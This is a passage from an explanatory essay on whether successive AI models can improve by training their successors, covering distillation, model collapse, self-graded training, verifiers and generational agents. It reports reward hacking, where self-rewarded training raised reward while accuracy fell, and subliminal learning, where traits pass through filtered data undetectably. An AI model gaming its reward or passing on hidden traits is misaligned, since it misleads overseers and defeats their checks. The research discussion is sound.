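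4. The unfinished R1 then wrote many solutions. DeepSeek kept the best and added material on other tasks, such as writing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers the pipeline, puts the total at about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek trained on these, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.
5. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning of their own.

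In the first step, each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so a weak model can spend a lot of computing on problems without improving.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that small models distilled from a larger one beat those DeepSeek tried to train directly by reinforcement learning. With 32 billion weights, the distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for the one trained by reinforcement learning. Part of the reason is probably that the large model had already found ways of reasoning that worked, and the small one could learn them without having to discover them itself.

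The comparison leaves out the resources used to train R1. It also shows skill passing from a large model to smaller ones, whereas progress across generations needs skill to pass upwards as well. The step from R1-Zero to R1 is closer to that. R1 acquired a skill that R1-Zero had learned by trial and error, with some of its faults corrected, and was then trained further. But people chose the problems, supplied the answer checks and designed each stage, so this isn't an example of a lineage improving by itself.

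Another weakness of learning from a teacher's text is that the student sees only situations the teacher gets into. Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance at each token of doing something the teacher never would. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63%, and after that it faces situations its training didn't cover. Thinking Machines Lab also cites evidence that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

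### Letting the successor make its own mistakes

In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher grades. "On-policy" means that the training examples come from the model in training. The student writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to choose each of the student's tokens at that point. Each token then gets a score:

score = log p_T(token) − log p_S(token)

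If the student gave a token a probability of 60% and the teacher would have given it 3%, the score is about −3, and training makes that token less likely in that situation. The score is positive if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, and zero if the two are equal.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it was entirely predictable from that reasoning. Reinforcement learning would have signalled only that the whole answer was wrong.

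On-policy distillation can take much less processor time than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) for a student that had already learned from a teacher's text and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

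Thinking Machines Lab's version started with a model that had trained on 400,000 of a teacher's answers and scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by training on more of the teacher's text would take about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the text already existed. This assumes the earlier trend would have continued.

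Another of their experiments is closer to a handover between generations. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a copy that started from the original weights. The student matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and needed roughly 50 to 100 times less computing in total. It could also match the teacher's score after practising on a single maths problem, because it was learning how the teacher worked through the problem as well as the answer. The researchers explain the difference by describing reinforcement learning as mostly a search through many strategies, whereas the student only has to learn the one that worked.

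The method can also restore skills that a model loses during further training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents and some chat, then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The score for following instructions, which had fallen from 85% to 79%, recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%. The researchers suggest alternating between training on new material and recovering old skills from an earlier version of the model.

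Putting these results into the earlier equation gives a rough estimate for AI. If test scores measure skill, 83 out of 85 is a fidelity of about 98%. If copying also takes 50 to 100 times fewer resources than discovery, skill would level off at between 23 and 30 lifetimes' worth. This estimate combines two unrelated experiments with small models, and it would change a lot if fidelity were a few percentage points higher or lower. Still, it suggests that modern distillation can support far more than one lifetime of accumulation, but not an unlimited amount.

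On-policy distillation passes on facts poorly. The teacher can only grade what the student writes, and a student that has never seen the company's documents won't write their contents, however many answers it generates. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trained the student on the documents first. The student can also score well by using just one of the teacher's approaches, so its answers may be less varied than the teacher's.

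| Route | What the successor receives | Can the design change? | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Every weight | Not by much | Old skills, once new training starts |
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next token | Yes, usually with the same vocabulary | Whatever the student is too small to represent |
| Training on written work | One token at each position | Yes | How to recover from its own mistakes |
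| On-policy distillation | A grade for each token it writes | Yes, usually with the same vocabulary | Facts it would never have written, and some variety |

Hinton's lecture is also relevant to the second row. A teacher with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens supplies 32,000 probabilities at each step, while a whole spoken sentence carries perhaps 100 bits. Most of those probabilities are tiny and easy to predict, so they carry far less information than you might expect from their number. Still, the speech experiment shows that they can replace a great deal of data.

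### What developers were doing in 2026

On-policy distillation has become a standard tool. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and two other Chinese models, MiMo and GLM-5, among the models that use it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for training models after pretraining that has it as a built-in option. The teacher can have a different architecture from the student, but both must divide text into the same tokens because the teacher scores the student's tokens one by one.

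Researchers are working around that restriction. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to model families that divide text differently. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers teachers whose owners don't reveal any probabilities. Its method trains a separate model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewards the student for answers which that model classifies as the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, students of every size did better than when they were trained only on its text. A company that can buy access to the answers of a rival's model can therefore get some of the benefit of on-policy distillation from it.

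Researchers are also starting to use the method earlier in training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues ordinary documents from selected points, writing up to 512 tokens each time. At each step, the teacher grades the student's 16 most likely next tokens using its own probabilities. Because this needs no correct answers or verifier, it can use far more material, but the student can also learn the teacher's errors.

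Agents that work on long tasks are closer to the reader's scheme. An agent's record contains its instructions, its actions and what happened after each one. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), the teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher also gets extra guidance about the task. The student learns to act like the teacher without seeing that guidance. This training moves whatever the guidance added from the context window into the student's weights.

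This is a small working version of what one of Byrnes's commenters suggested. If agents could write useful guidance after a week of work, their successors could absorb it this way. That wouldn't answer Byrnes's doubts about entirely new concepts, because a teacher that doesn't understand its guidance can't pass it on.

Token-by-token grading may not suit long tasks well. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls it "myopic" because each score reflects only the next token, not what that token might lead to. The alternative is to give each token credit for what follows it, which turns distillation into a reinforcement-learning problem. Thinking Machines Lab tried looking further ahead and found no practical benefit, but it tested mostly on maths problems, which are easier in this respect than tasks where an agent's poor decision causes trouble days later.

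### When is a teacher worth having?

Even free lessons can be a waste of time. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied when distillation beats ordinary pretraining, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model's cross-entropy, or how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For ordinary training, this follows the formula

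L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and the other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. More weights or more data reduce the second term, but with diminishing returns.

For a distilled student, the result depends on its own size, on how much it trains, and on the teacher's cross-entropy. Two teachers that predict text equally well are equally useful, even if one is much larger than the other. Busbridge and colleagues drew three practical conclusions:

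- Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing, which is higher for larger students. With enough data and computing, ordinary training does at least as well.
- If the developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it should skip the teacher and train the student directly.
- A better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, the student finds it harder to match, and eventually this outweighs the benefit. The researchers call this the capacity gap, and trace it to differences in how well the two models can learn, of which size is only one cause.

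A lineage avoids the second problem because the predecessor already exists and has been earning money. The first is more serious, because a new flagship model often trains on more data with more computing power than its predecessor had, and may well pass the point where the old model's probabilities stop helping. This fits the successes that Busbridge and colleagues list, such as Google's Gemma, in which small models learned from larger ones.

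But their teachers and students all learned from the same collection of English web pages, so a student could have learned anything its teacher knew by reading more of them. The experience of a million working agents isn't on the web, and neither were the strategies that R1-Zero found. Without a teacher, a student would have to repeat the search for skills like these, which in the Qwen3 comparison took ten times as long and worked less well. So a predecessor is probably most useful for teaching what it learned after pretraining.

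### Can a successor beat its teacher?

On-policy distillation alone doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher, since the scores it learns from fall to zero once the two agree. A teacher with better test scores isn't always useful either. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the method works only if the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers abilities the student hasn't already met in training. In one of its tests, teachers from the same family with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights were practically indistinguishable to the student.

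A student model can still outperform an imperfect teacher if it starts out more capable. OpenAI researchers popularized this idea in 2023 as weak-to-strong generalization. To study whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they used a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a method that encouraged it to favour its own answers when they differed from the weak model's, GPT-4 typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

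They measured how much of the gap the student closed between the weak teacher's score and the score the student would get if trained on perfect answers. If those scores are 60% and 90%, a student that scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers has closed half the gap. GPT-4 could close part of the gap because it had already learned most of the relevant skills in pretraining, and the weak answers mainly showed it which ones to use. Busbridge and colleagues later saw students beat their teachers in pretraining as well, in a study where students could be larger than their teachers.

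This is good news for anyone supervising a stronger model, but it only weakly supports the reader's scheme. The extra skill came from GPT-4's larger training run on human text, not from anything GPT-2 had experienced. A series of models that improved only in this way would stop improving when people stopped supplying more data or building larger models.

A model can surpass its predecessor by learning from the predecessor's own answers, if those answers are better than its typical ones. R1-Zero got 77.9% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per question, but 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many attempts. A successor that learned to give that most common answer on its first attempt would beat its predecessor without any new human data. A successor could also improve by learning from answers a teacher model gave with extra guidance, or from solutions that passed a verifier.

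The successor can also practise further once it has caught up. DeepSeek did this with R1, and Miles lets developers combine a teacher's grades with a reward for completing the task. The teacher's grades quickly bring the student up to the predecessor's level, and the reward can then improve it further. The next generation benefits from this extra practice only if the reward favours work that is actually better. A majority vote among the model's own attempts can't guarantee that, because most of them may contain the same mistake.

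## Do mistakes pile up when each model learns from the last?

Byrnes expects that having models train their successors would eventually fail because the models would inherit mistakes and add to them. In his reply to the reader who imagined Opus 9 training Opus 10, he first dismissed the crudest version, in which a model trains on everything it writes. He then considered a better version, in which the model thinks about a question, writes up its conclusion, and trains only on the write-up. He thought this might work a little. But some of the conclusions would be wrong, and the model would learn them and make further mistakes based on them. He predicted that the model would get steadily worse in the long run.

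### Why a model learns nothing from its own samples

Training on text moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. If the model wrote the text itself, the two already match. Suppose it answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A very large sample of its answers will be 70% A and 30% B, so the average loss in training is

L = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

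where q is the probability the model gives to A after training. The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, which is where the model started. Training changes nothing, whether or not A is correct.

This assumes a temperature of 1, at which a program picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. Developers often use a lower temperature to get more predictable text. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, or about 85/15. A successor trained on those answers will give A 85% of the time, and if the developer samples from it at 0.5 again, the next successor will be at 97/3. One more round takes A to 99.9%. This improves reliability if A is correct, but almost eliminates the right answer if B is correct. Temperatures above 1 move the split towards 50/50 instead.

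A commenter in the exchange with Byrnes pointed out that raising the temperature later would restore the original split, so sharpening destroys less than it seems to. That is true with unlimited samples, but in a limited sample, rare answers can disappear permanently. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among 1,000 samples. If it didn't appear, a successor that matched those samples exactly would never give it, and neither would any later model. After enough rounds, only one answer remains, and in the 70/30 case there is a 30% chance that it's B. The same kind of sampling noise damaged the Qwen model that Thinking Machines Lab trained on its own answers.

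### Model collapse and the value of old data

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this process model collapse. They worried that future models would learn from a web full of text generated by earlier models. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles that data and is often much less varied.

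They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of each 64-token block in the articles, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset, and so on for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance worsened only slightly.

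The continuations came from a search for the most probable text, not from random sampling. This works much like sampling at a low temperature, so the experiment's design probably caused some of the drift towards common phrases.

The result became famous as a warning that AI would get worse as it trained on its own output, but developers don't usually throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when old data is kept. They trained series of small models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. Each generation started from random weights. In some series, the latest model's stories replaced the previous training data, and in others they were added to it. Replacement made the models steadily worse, and by the eighth generation one was producing words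 like "possibilitant". In the series that kept all the data, later models predicted unseen stories at least as well as the first.

A fixed reference from outside the series protected these models. It didn't have to be written by humans, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories.

The researchers also proved a version of this for a much simpler learner, one that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulate, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. An intermediate option is to discard the old data but generate a larger new set each time.

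| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a growing set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

*Approximate error, as a multiple of the first generation's.*

Image models trained on photographs of faces still got worse when the data accumulated, although much more slowly, and they stopped generating details such as glasses.

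Researchers have since disagreed about how much old data protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes work that found that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that collapse can persist even when developers mix in real data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that prevention takes more human data than earlier studies implied. But Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that any fixed share of fresh real data is enough to avoid collapse in the long run, even if the learner can't tell which data are real. Their proof covers a learner that repeatedly estimates a bell curve from all the data it has collected.

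The learner can converge on the truth even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. With batches of constant size, the learner converges exactly when the sum of (real share in batch t)/t grows without limit. This happens if the share falls like 1/log t, but if it falls like 1/√t, the sum stays finite and the learner's errors never fully disappear.

However, reaching that long-run result can take a very long time. Turgeman and Tirer found that learning is as fast as possible when less than half of each batch is generated, and slows down beyond that. Their equations imply that halving the squared error of the estimated average takes about twice as much data in the first case, but about 32 times as much when 90% of each batch is generated.

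Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping old data or steadily adding a little new data prevents collapse in many settings if the word means that errors grow without limit, but collapse is much harder to avoid if it means doing worse than a model trained on real data alone. Neither finding shows whether a lineage can improve, because all these experiments reward a model for reproducing a fixed body of data, whereas a successor that gains skill has to differ from its predecessor in ways that make it better.

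### When a model grades its own answers

Byrnes's second version needs some way to decide which conclusions are worth learning, and the simplest is to let the model itself decide. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the closest test so far of his prediction. A small Qwen model trained on about 17,000 maths problems without seeing the right answers. It made several attempts at each problem, and training rewarded the attempts that agreed with the majority.

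At first this worked as well as training with the real answers, or slightly better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers varied the main settings and tried five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding answers for their total probability produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

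The reason is the same as for low temperatures. Each update makes the majority answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. He and colleagues proved that if the majority answer doesn't change along the way, the model ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. On 22 of them, it only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

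This looks a lot like the lock-in that Byrnes described, including the early gains. But errors on one problem didn't always spread to others. When the researchers trained the model on single problems that it mostly got wrong, it still learned to solve two other problems it had never seen. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reports that training stayed stable on sets of 128 problems or fewer and went wrong on sets of 512 or more. It attributes collapse to how problems affect one another during training. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem.

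A result from Apple seems to contradict all this. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions without checking any of them. The model's success rate on a set of newer problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hard problems in that set, its chance of at least one success in five tries rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

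The method avoids the fixed point because it changes how the model samples. It raises the temperature but also cuts off the least likely tokens. The cutoff removes potential bugs at places in a program where only one token is right, and it leaves most of the good choices at places where several could work, such as the start of a function. These small improvements add up over a whole program. If a program has 500 places where a slip would ruin it, lowering the chance of a slip at each from 0.1% to 0.05% raises the chance of getting through them all from 61% to 78%.

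The solutions didn't have to be good for training to help. In one run, about 62% of them contained no usable code, and the trained model still reached 48.1%. The model probably wasn't learning new programming knowledge from them. Training more likely made it better at using what it already knew, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude. This one-off gain is useful to a successor, but it gives no reason to expect the same gain in the next generation.

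### How unreliable agents can teach

Mistakes are much less likely to pile up when something outside the model can check its work. Suppose an agent solves a type of problem only 5% of the time. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so 64 tries have about a 96% chance of producing at least one solution that a verifier can pick out for the successor.

Real verifiers make mistakes, and these matter more when correct answers are rare. If a share p of the attempts is correct, and the verifier passes every correct attempt plus a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted work that is correct is

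p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Correct attempts | Wrong attempts that pass | Accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 5% | 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

Almost half of what the verifier accepts here is wrong, even though it catches 95% of errors. The fourth row matters most for a lineage because successors move on to harder problems, where their first attempts succeed less often. A verifier that was good enough for the last generation may then accept mostly errors.

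Still, even the verifier in the first row could be enough if its mistakes were random, because each round of checking would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 20. A successor that imitated the accepted work would be right 51% of the time. If its attempts went through the same verifier, 95% of the accepted work would be correct, and another round would bring this to 99.8%.

Now suppose the verifier instead always passes one particular wrong answer, which makes up the same 5% of the errors, and rejects all the others. The first successor is again right 51% of the time, but whenever it is wrong, it gives the answer that the verifier passes. The verifier therefore accepts everything in the next round, and the lineage stays at 51% forever. So whether a verifier keeps missing the same errors matters more than how many it misses.

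Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In their model, filtering by an outside verifier prevents collapse and often brings quick gains. But in the long run, the learner converges on the verifier's estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier changes how fast it gets there but not where it ends up. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

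They also trained an image model on just 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became badly degraded without a filter, but when a verifier filtered the output, they became sharp enough to compare with those from a model trained on all 60,000 images in the collection. The extra information came from the verifier, which could be a person or a better model. A lineage can therefore improve if it has a good verifier, but the verifier limits how much it can improve.

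Training on checked successes is already common. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers. The developer keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, trains the model on it and repeats the cycle. Zhang and colleagues group STaR with ReST-EM, a later method that also filters a model's work for correctness. In expert iteration, a closely related idea, a slow search finds better answers than the model's first guess, and the model trains to give those answers directly, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero learned chess this way, using the rules of the game to determine who had won.

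STaR's check can accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Tests for a computer program have a similar flaw, since a program can pass them all and still fail on a case nobody thought of. Proof checkers such as Lean come much closer to the ideal. Finding a proof can take a mathematician years, while checking a formal one may take seconds. As He and colleagues point out, a compiler or proof checker also doesn't get less reliable as the model improves. If f is practically zero, the accepted work will be correct even when the success rate is tiny, which helps explain why AI made such rapid progress in mathematics in 2026. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

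The table doesn't show that selection also favors problems the model could already solve fairly often. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each try, 64 tries will produce a solution less than 1% of the time. To keep the model improving, a developer needs problems that it can solve only some of the time, or many more attempts at each problem.

### When there is no verifier

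Byrnes has a broader theory of what a self-improving lineage would need. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he names three ingredients of progress:

1. Generation means producing new ideas or variations and passing them on.
2. Selection means keeping the ones that work or make sense.
3. Open-ended accumulation means building new ideas on top of those that survived.

Evolution and science both have all three. Byrnes thinks that Pope's account of the human leap concentrates on the first and leaves out the other two. If AI systems only generate, people have to select, and without them the result may be a lot of nonsense. He mentions the misleading AI-generated pictures that had begun to fill image searches.

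When Byrnes wrote this, he thought public models lacked the third ingredient. A person who notices that an idea makes no sense can drop it permanently, and a scientific community can delete it from the next edition of the textbook. A model can notice the same thing in the middle of a task, but the correction is lost when the session ends. The reader's scheme has a good answer to this, because the training data for Opus 10 can serve as the new textbook, though someone or something still has to decide what goes into it.

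Selection can work through new evidence, such as an experiment or a bankruptcy, or through what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with everything else. Natural selection uses only evidence. Mathematicians relied almost entirely on discernment for most of their history, and their discernment improved as they worked. Byrnes thinks most human progress uses both. Lean can replace discernment in checking whether a proof is valid, but nothing similar exists for law, macroeconomics, military strategy or moral philosophy.

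Byrnes imagines a cynic replying that people don't make progress in those fields either, and for the same reason. He sees some truth in this but thinks it goes much too far. The cynic does have a point, though, because if human judgement also struggles without feedback, an AI lineage wouldn't need perfect judgement to match it.

One commenter who answered Byrnes's prediction objected on more practical grounds that model collapse, as they understood it, came from training on output that nobody had curated or compared with the real world. Agents doing real intellectual work would run experiments, gather new data and consult people, and training on the results could be very different. This seems right, within limits. A million instances that spend a week at work will meet failed tests, angry customers and colleagues who fix their mistakes. These are all verifiers of a sort, independent of the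 model's own opinion, though they're slow and often unclear.

People could also review the work directly. If each instance wrote one report on its week of work, there would be a million reports. At an hour per report, reviewing them all would take about 500 experts a year. If automatic checks first cut the number to 10,000, five experts could review them in a year. An AI company could afford that, but the review would only work if the experts could recognise good work.

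Byrnes would answer that someone still has to guess which experiment would be informative and work out what the results mean. He compares evidence to fuel, and this discernment to the engine and the steering wheel. He notes that in any science, some people make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. This is a good reason not to judge a lineage by how much data it collects, but it doesn't show that models lack discernment. Byrnes imagines someone objecting that a chatbot will give a decent answer if asked whether an idea is plausible, and he replies that he never said models lacked it.

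Whether mistakes pile up depends on two rates. Suppose each generation corrects a share r of the errors it inherits and makes e new ones. Byrnes expects inherited errors to cause others, so suppose too that each inherited error leads to k more on average. The number of errors then changes from E to

E′ = (1 − r + k)E + e

If r is larger than k, the number of errors levels off at e/(r − k). For example, if each generation adds 50 new errors, corrects a fifth of the old ones, and makes another 0.1 for each old one, the total levels off at about 500. If each old error causes 0.25 more instead, the total grows by at least 5% a generation indefinitely. So even if some mistakes are locked in, Byrnes's prediction holds only if old mistakes cause new ones faster than later generations correct them.

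Nobody has measured r or k for a real lineage. The majority-vote experiments suggest that r is very low when a model can rely only on its initial answers. r should be higher when checking an answer is easier than producing one, even if the model does the checking. In a preliminary test by He and colleagues, a model that learned from its own checks kept improving and didn't collapse.

Better judgement might also carry over from subjects with verifiers to subjects without them. Byrnes notes that training on problems with known answers improved models on new scientific and technical problems, but he had heard that the same models got slightly worse at poetry.

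### Traits that pass through filtered data

Even a perfect verifier wouldn't block everything a developer might want to keep out of a successor. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a fondness for owls, for instance, and had it write something unrelated, such as a list of numbers. They filtered the output and used it to train a copy of the original model, which had no fondness for owls. The copy began to prefer owls too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that the effect also occurred with computer code and written reasoning.

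Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. Their explanation is that models from the same base start with the same weights, and a teacher with a new trait has moved only a short distance from them. When the student learns to imitate any of the teacher's output, even numbers, its weights tend to move in the same direction, so it picks up the trait too.

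Later work found that the effect doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, but is far weaker without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of small trials and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When the teacher and student started as the same model from the Pythia series, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did. Among these, the probability of naming that animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different architectures, only 14% of students beat every control, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

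In Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often the biased teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues recorded these frequencies, then made up new lists with the same frequencies but in random order. These lists still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models, they transferred only 5% to 36%, so the frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers disagree about how subliminal learning works. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed push on a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour. Preferences that such a push couldn't produce, including ones for raccoons and frogs, didn't transfer. Tang and colleagues found a similar link between steering and transfer, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA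 Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that limits how much training can change a model, but Tang and colleagues also got the effect without it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students also pick up preferences related to the teacher's, and that these often grow more than the original.

An AI lineage can easily meet the conditions for strong transfer. If Opus 10 starts from Opus 9's weights and trains on Opus 9's work, the teacher and student begin as the same model. Even if a verifier confirmed that all of that work was correct, the choice of words or numbers could still pass on a bias. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher grades, also passed on preferences, and did so more consistently than training on the teacher's lists. Starting each generation from new random weights should weaken the effect, but each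 generation would then have to relearn the old skills.

The published experiments mostly cover a single handover from one model to the next. Xie and Hu suggest testing whether traits survive several rounds of distillation. If they do, a developer would have to test how each successor behaves, because inspecting its training data wouldn't reveal the inherited traits.

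## Does replacing a learner beat keeping it?

Starting each generation from new random weights removes some inherited faults, but the new model must relearn what the old one knew. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the benefit can outweigh that loss. They compared a line of short-lived agents with a single agent that lived as long as all of them combined.

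### A line of small agents

The agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning on three tasks. In Memory Sequence, an agent guesses the digits of a hidden sequence one at a time, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong one. In Goal Sequence, it moves around a 7-by-7 grid, seeing only the nine squares in front of it, and has to discover the order in which to visit three types of goal. The third task is a travelling-salesperson problem, in which the agent looks for a short route through a set of cities without seeing all of their locations.

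A successor shares a world with its predecessor and can watch what it does, but doesn't get its weights or any advice. Training rewards the successor only for its own score, never for imitation, so it has to learn when its predecessor is worth following. The chance of seeing the predecessor at any moment falls steadily from 100% to zero, so the successor is acting alone by the end of its life.

Cook and colleagues ran this in two versions. In the in-weights version, a life is a whole training run, and each generation starts with random weights. In the in-context version, the weights stay fixed after an initial training phase. A life is a few attempts at one new problem, and the agent holds what it learns in working memory, which starts empty in each generation. They compare the in-weights version to building up skills and the in-context version to building up knowledge.

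The line of agents beat the single agent in both versions. In the version with changing weights, one round of accumulation on Memory Sequence was enough to beat a single agent trained for five generations' worth of time. On Goal Sequence, the line beat a single agent trained for as long as four rounds of accumulation. On the travelling-salesperson task, it overtook the single agent trained for five generations' worth of time after two generations, but later generations added little.

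The researchers think the single agents settled too early on habits from their first experiences, a problem called primacy bias. To check, they periodically reset the last two layers of the agent's decision network to random values. This helped single agents, so part of the benefit of a successor comes from starting fresh. But agents with both resets and predecessors scored higher than agents with only one, so watching a predecessor also helped.

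For the in-context version, agents first had to learn how to learn from others. They practised with an "oracle", a demonstrator that could see the answer but made mistakes because the researchers corrupted its information. If the oracle was too accurate, agents relied on it and didn't learn to explore, but if it was too random, they never learned to watch anyone. Goal Sequence needed a more accurate oracle than Memory Sequence, but still an imperfect one. On Memory Sequence, later generations beat the oracles they had practised with. Nakata and Takezawa's simulation also worked better with slightly unreliable teachers.

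The comparison gave the line of generations more total experience than the single agent. By the researchers' formula, the single agent gets T × G steps, where T is the number of steps each generation lives and G is the number of generations. But each generation contained three to eight agents. With five agents in each of five generations, the line would use 25 lives' worth of experience and the single agent only five. Successors on Goal Sequence also watched only the best of their predecessors. A stricter test would run five long-lived agents and keep the best one. The in-context result on the travelling-salesperson task is weaker still, because the agent meant for long lives made no meaningful progress in training, so the researchers compared the line only with an agent trained for short lives.

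*Language and Experience* (2025) tested passing skills on through text alone. Each agent had two lives in a video game, then wrote advice for the next agent. Over ten generations, scores rose in every game that the first generation hadn't already mastered, though in two games later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of those games was a puzzle in which a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so even a player with perfect advice could fail.

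*Time Without Death* (Liu, 2026) kept the task, the learning rule and the computing the same and varied only what happened to an agent's skill when the agent died. The population's ability rose over the generations if successors received a direct copy of the skill, and also if the skill was lost but the agent had written some of it down. Ability levelled off if each successor started from nothing. Liu also gave each population's written record to complete newcomers. They scored about 93% with the record from the population that wrote things down, but only about 50%, no better than chance, with the record from the population that copied skills directly. The 50% score follows from the design, because agents in that population never wrote anything.

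In another run in Liu's study, agents could choose whether to write, but writing put the writer at a disadvantage, and it mostly didn't spread. A newcomer could relearn the task within its own life, so inheriting a record helped little. This suggests that succession helps mainly with skills that are hard to rediscover, which may be why a few generations were enough to exhaust some of Cook's tasks.

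### Two troubles of a long life

Networks that train for a long time can suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. They can also lose plasticity, which means they get worse at learning new skills even if they retain the old ones.

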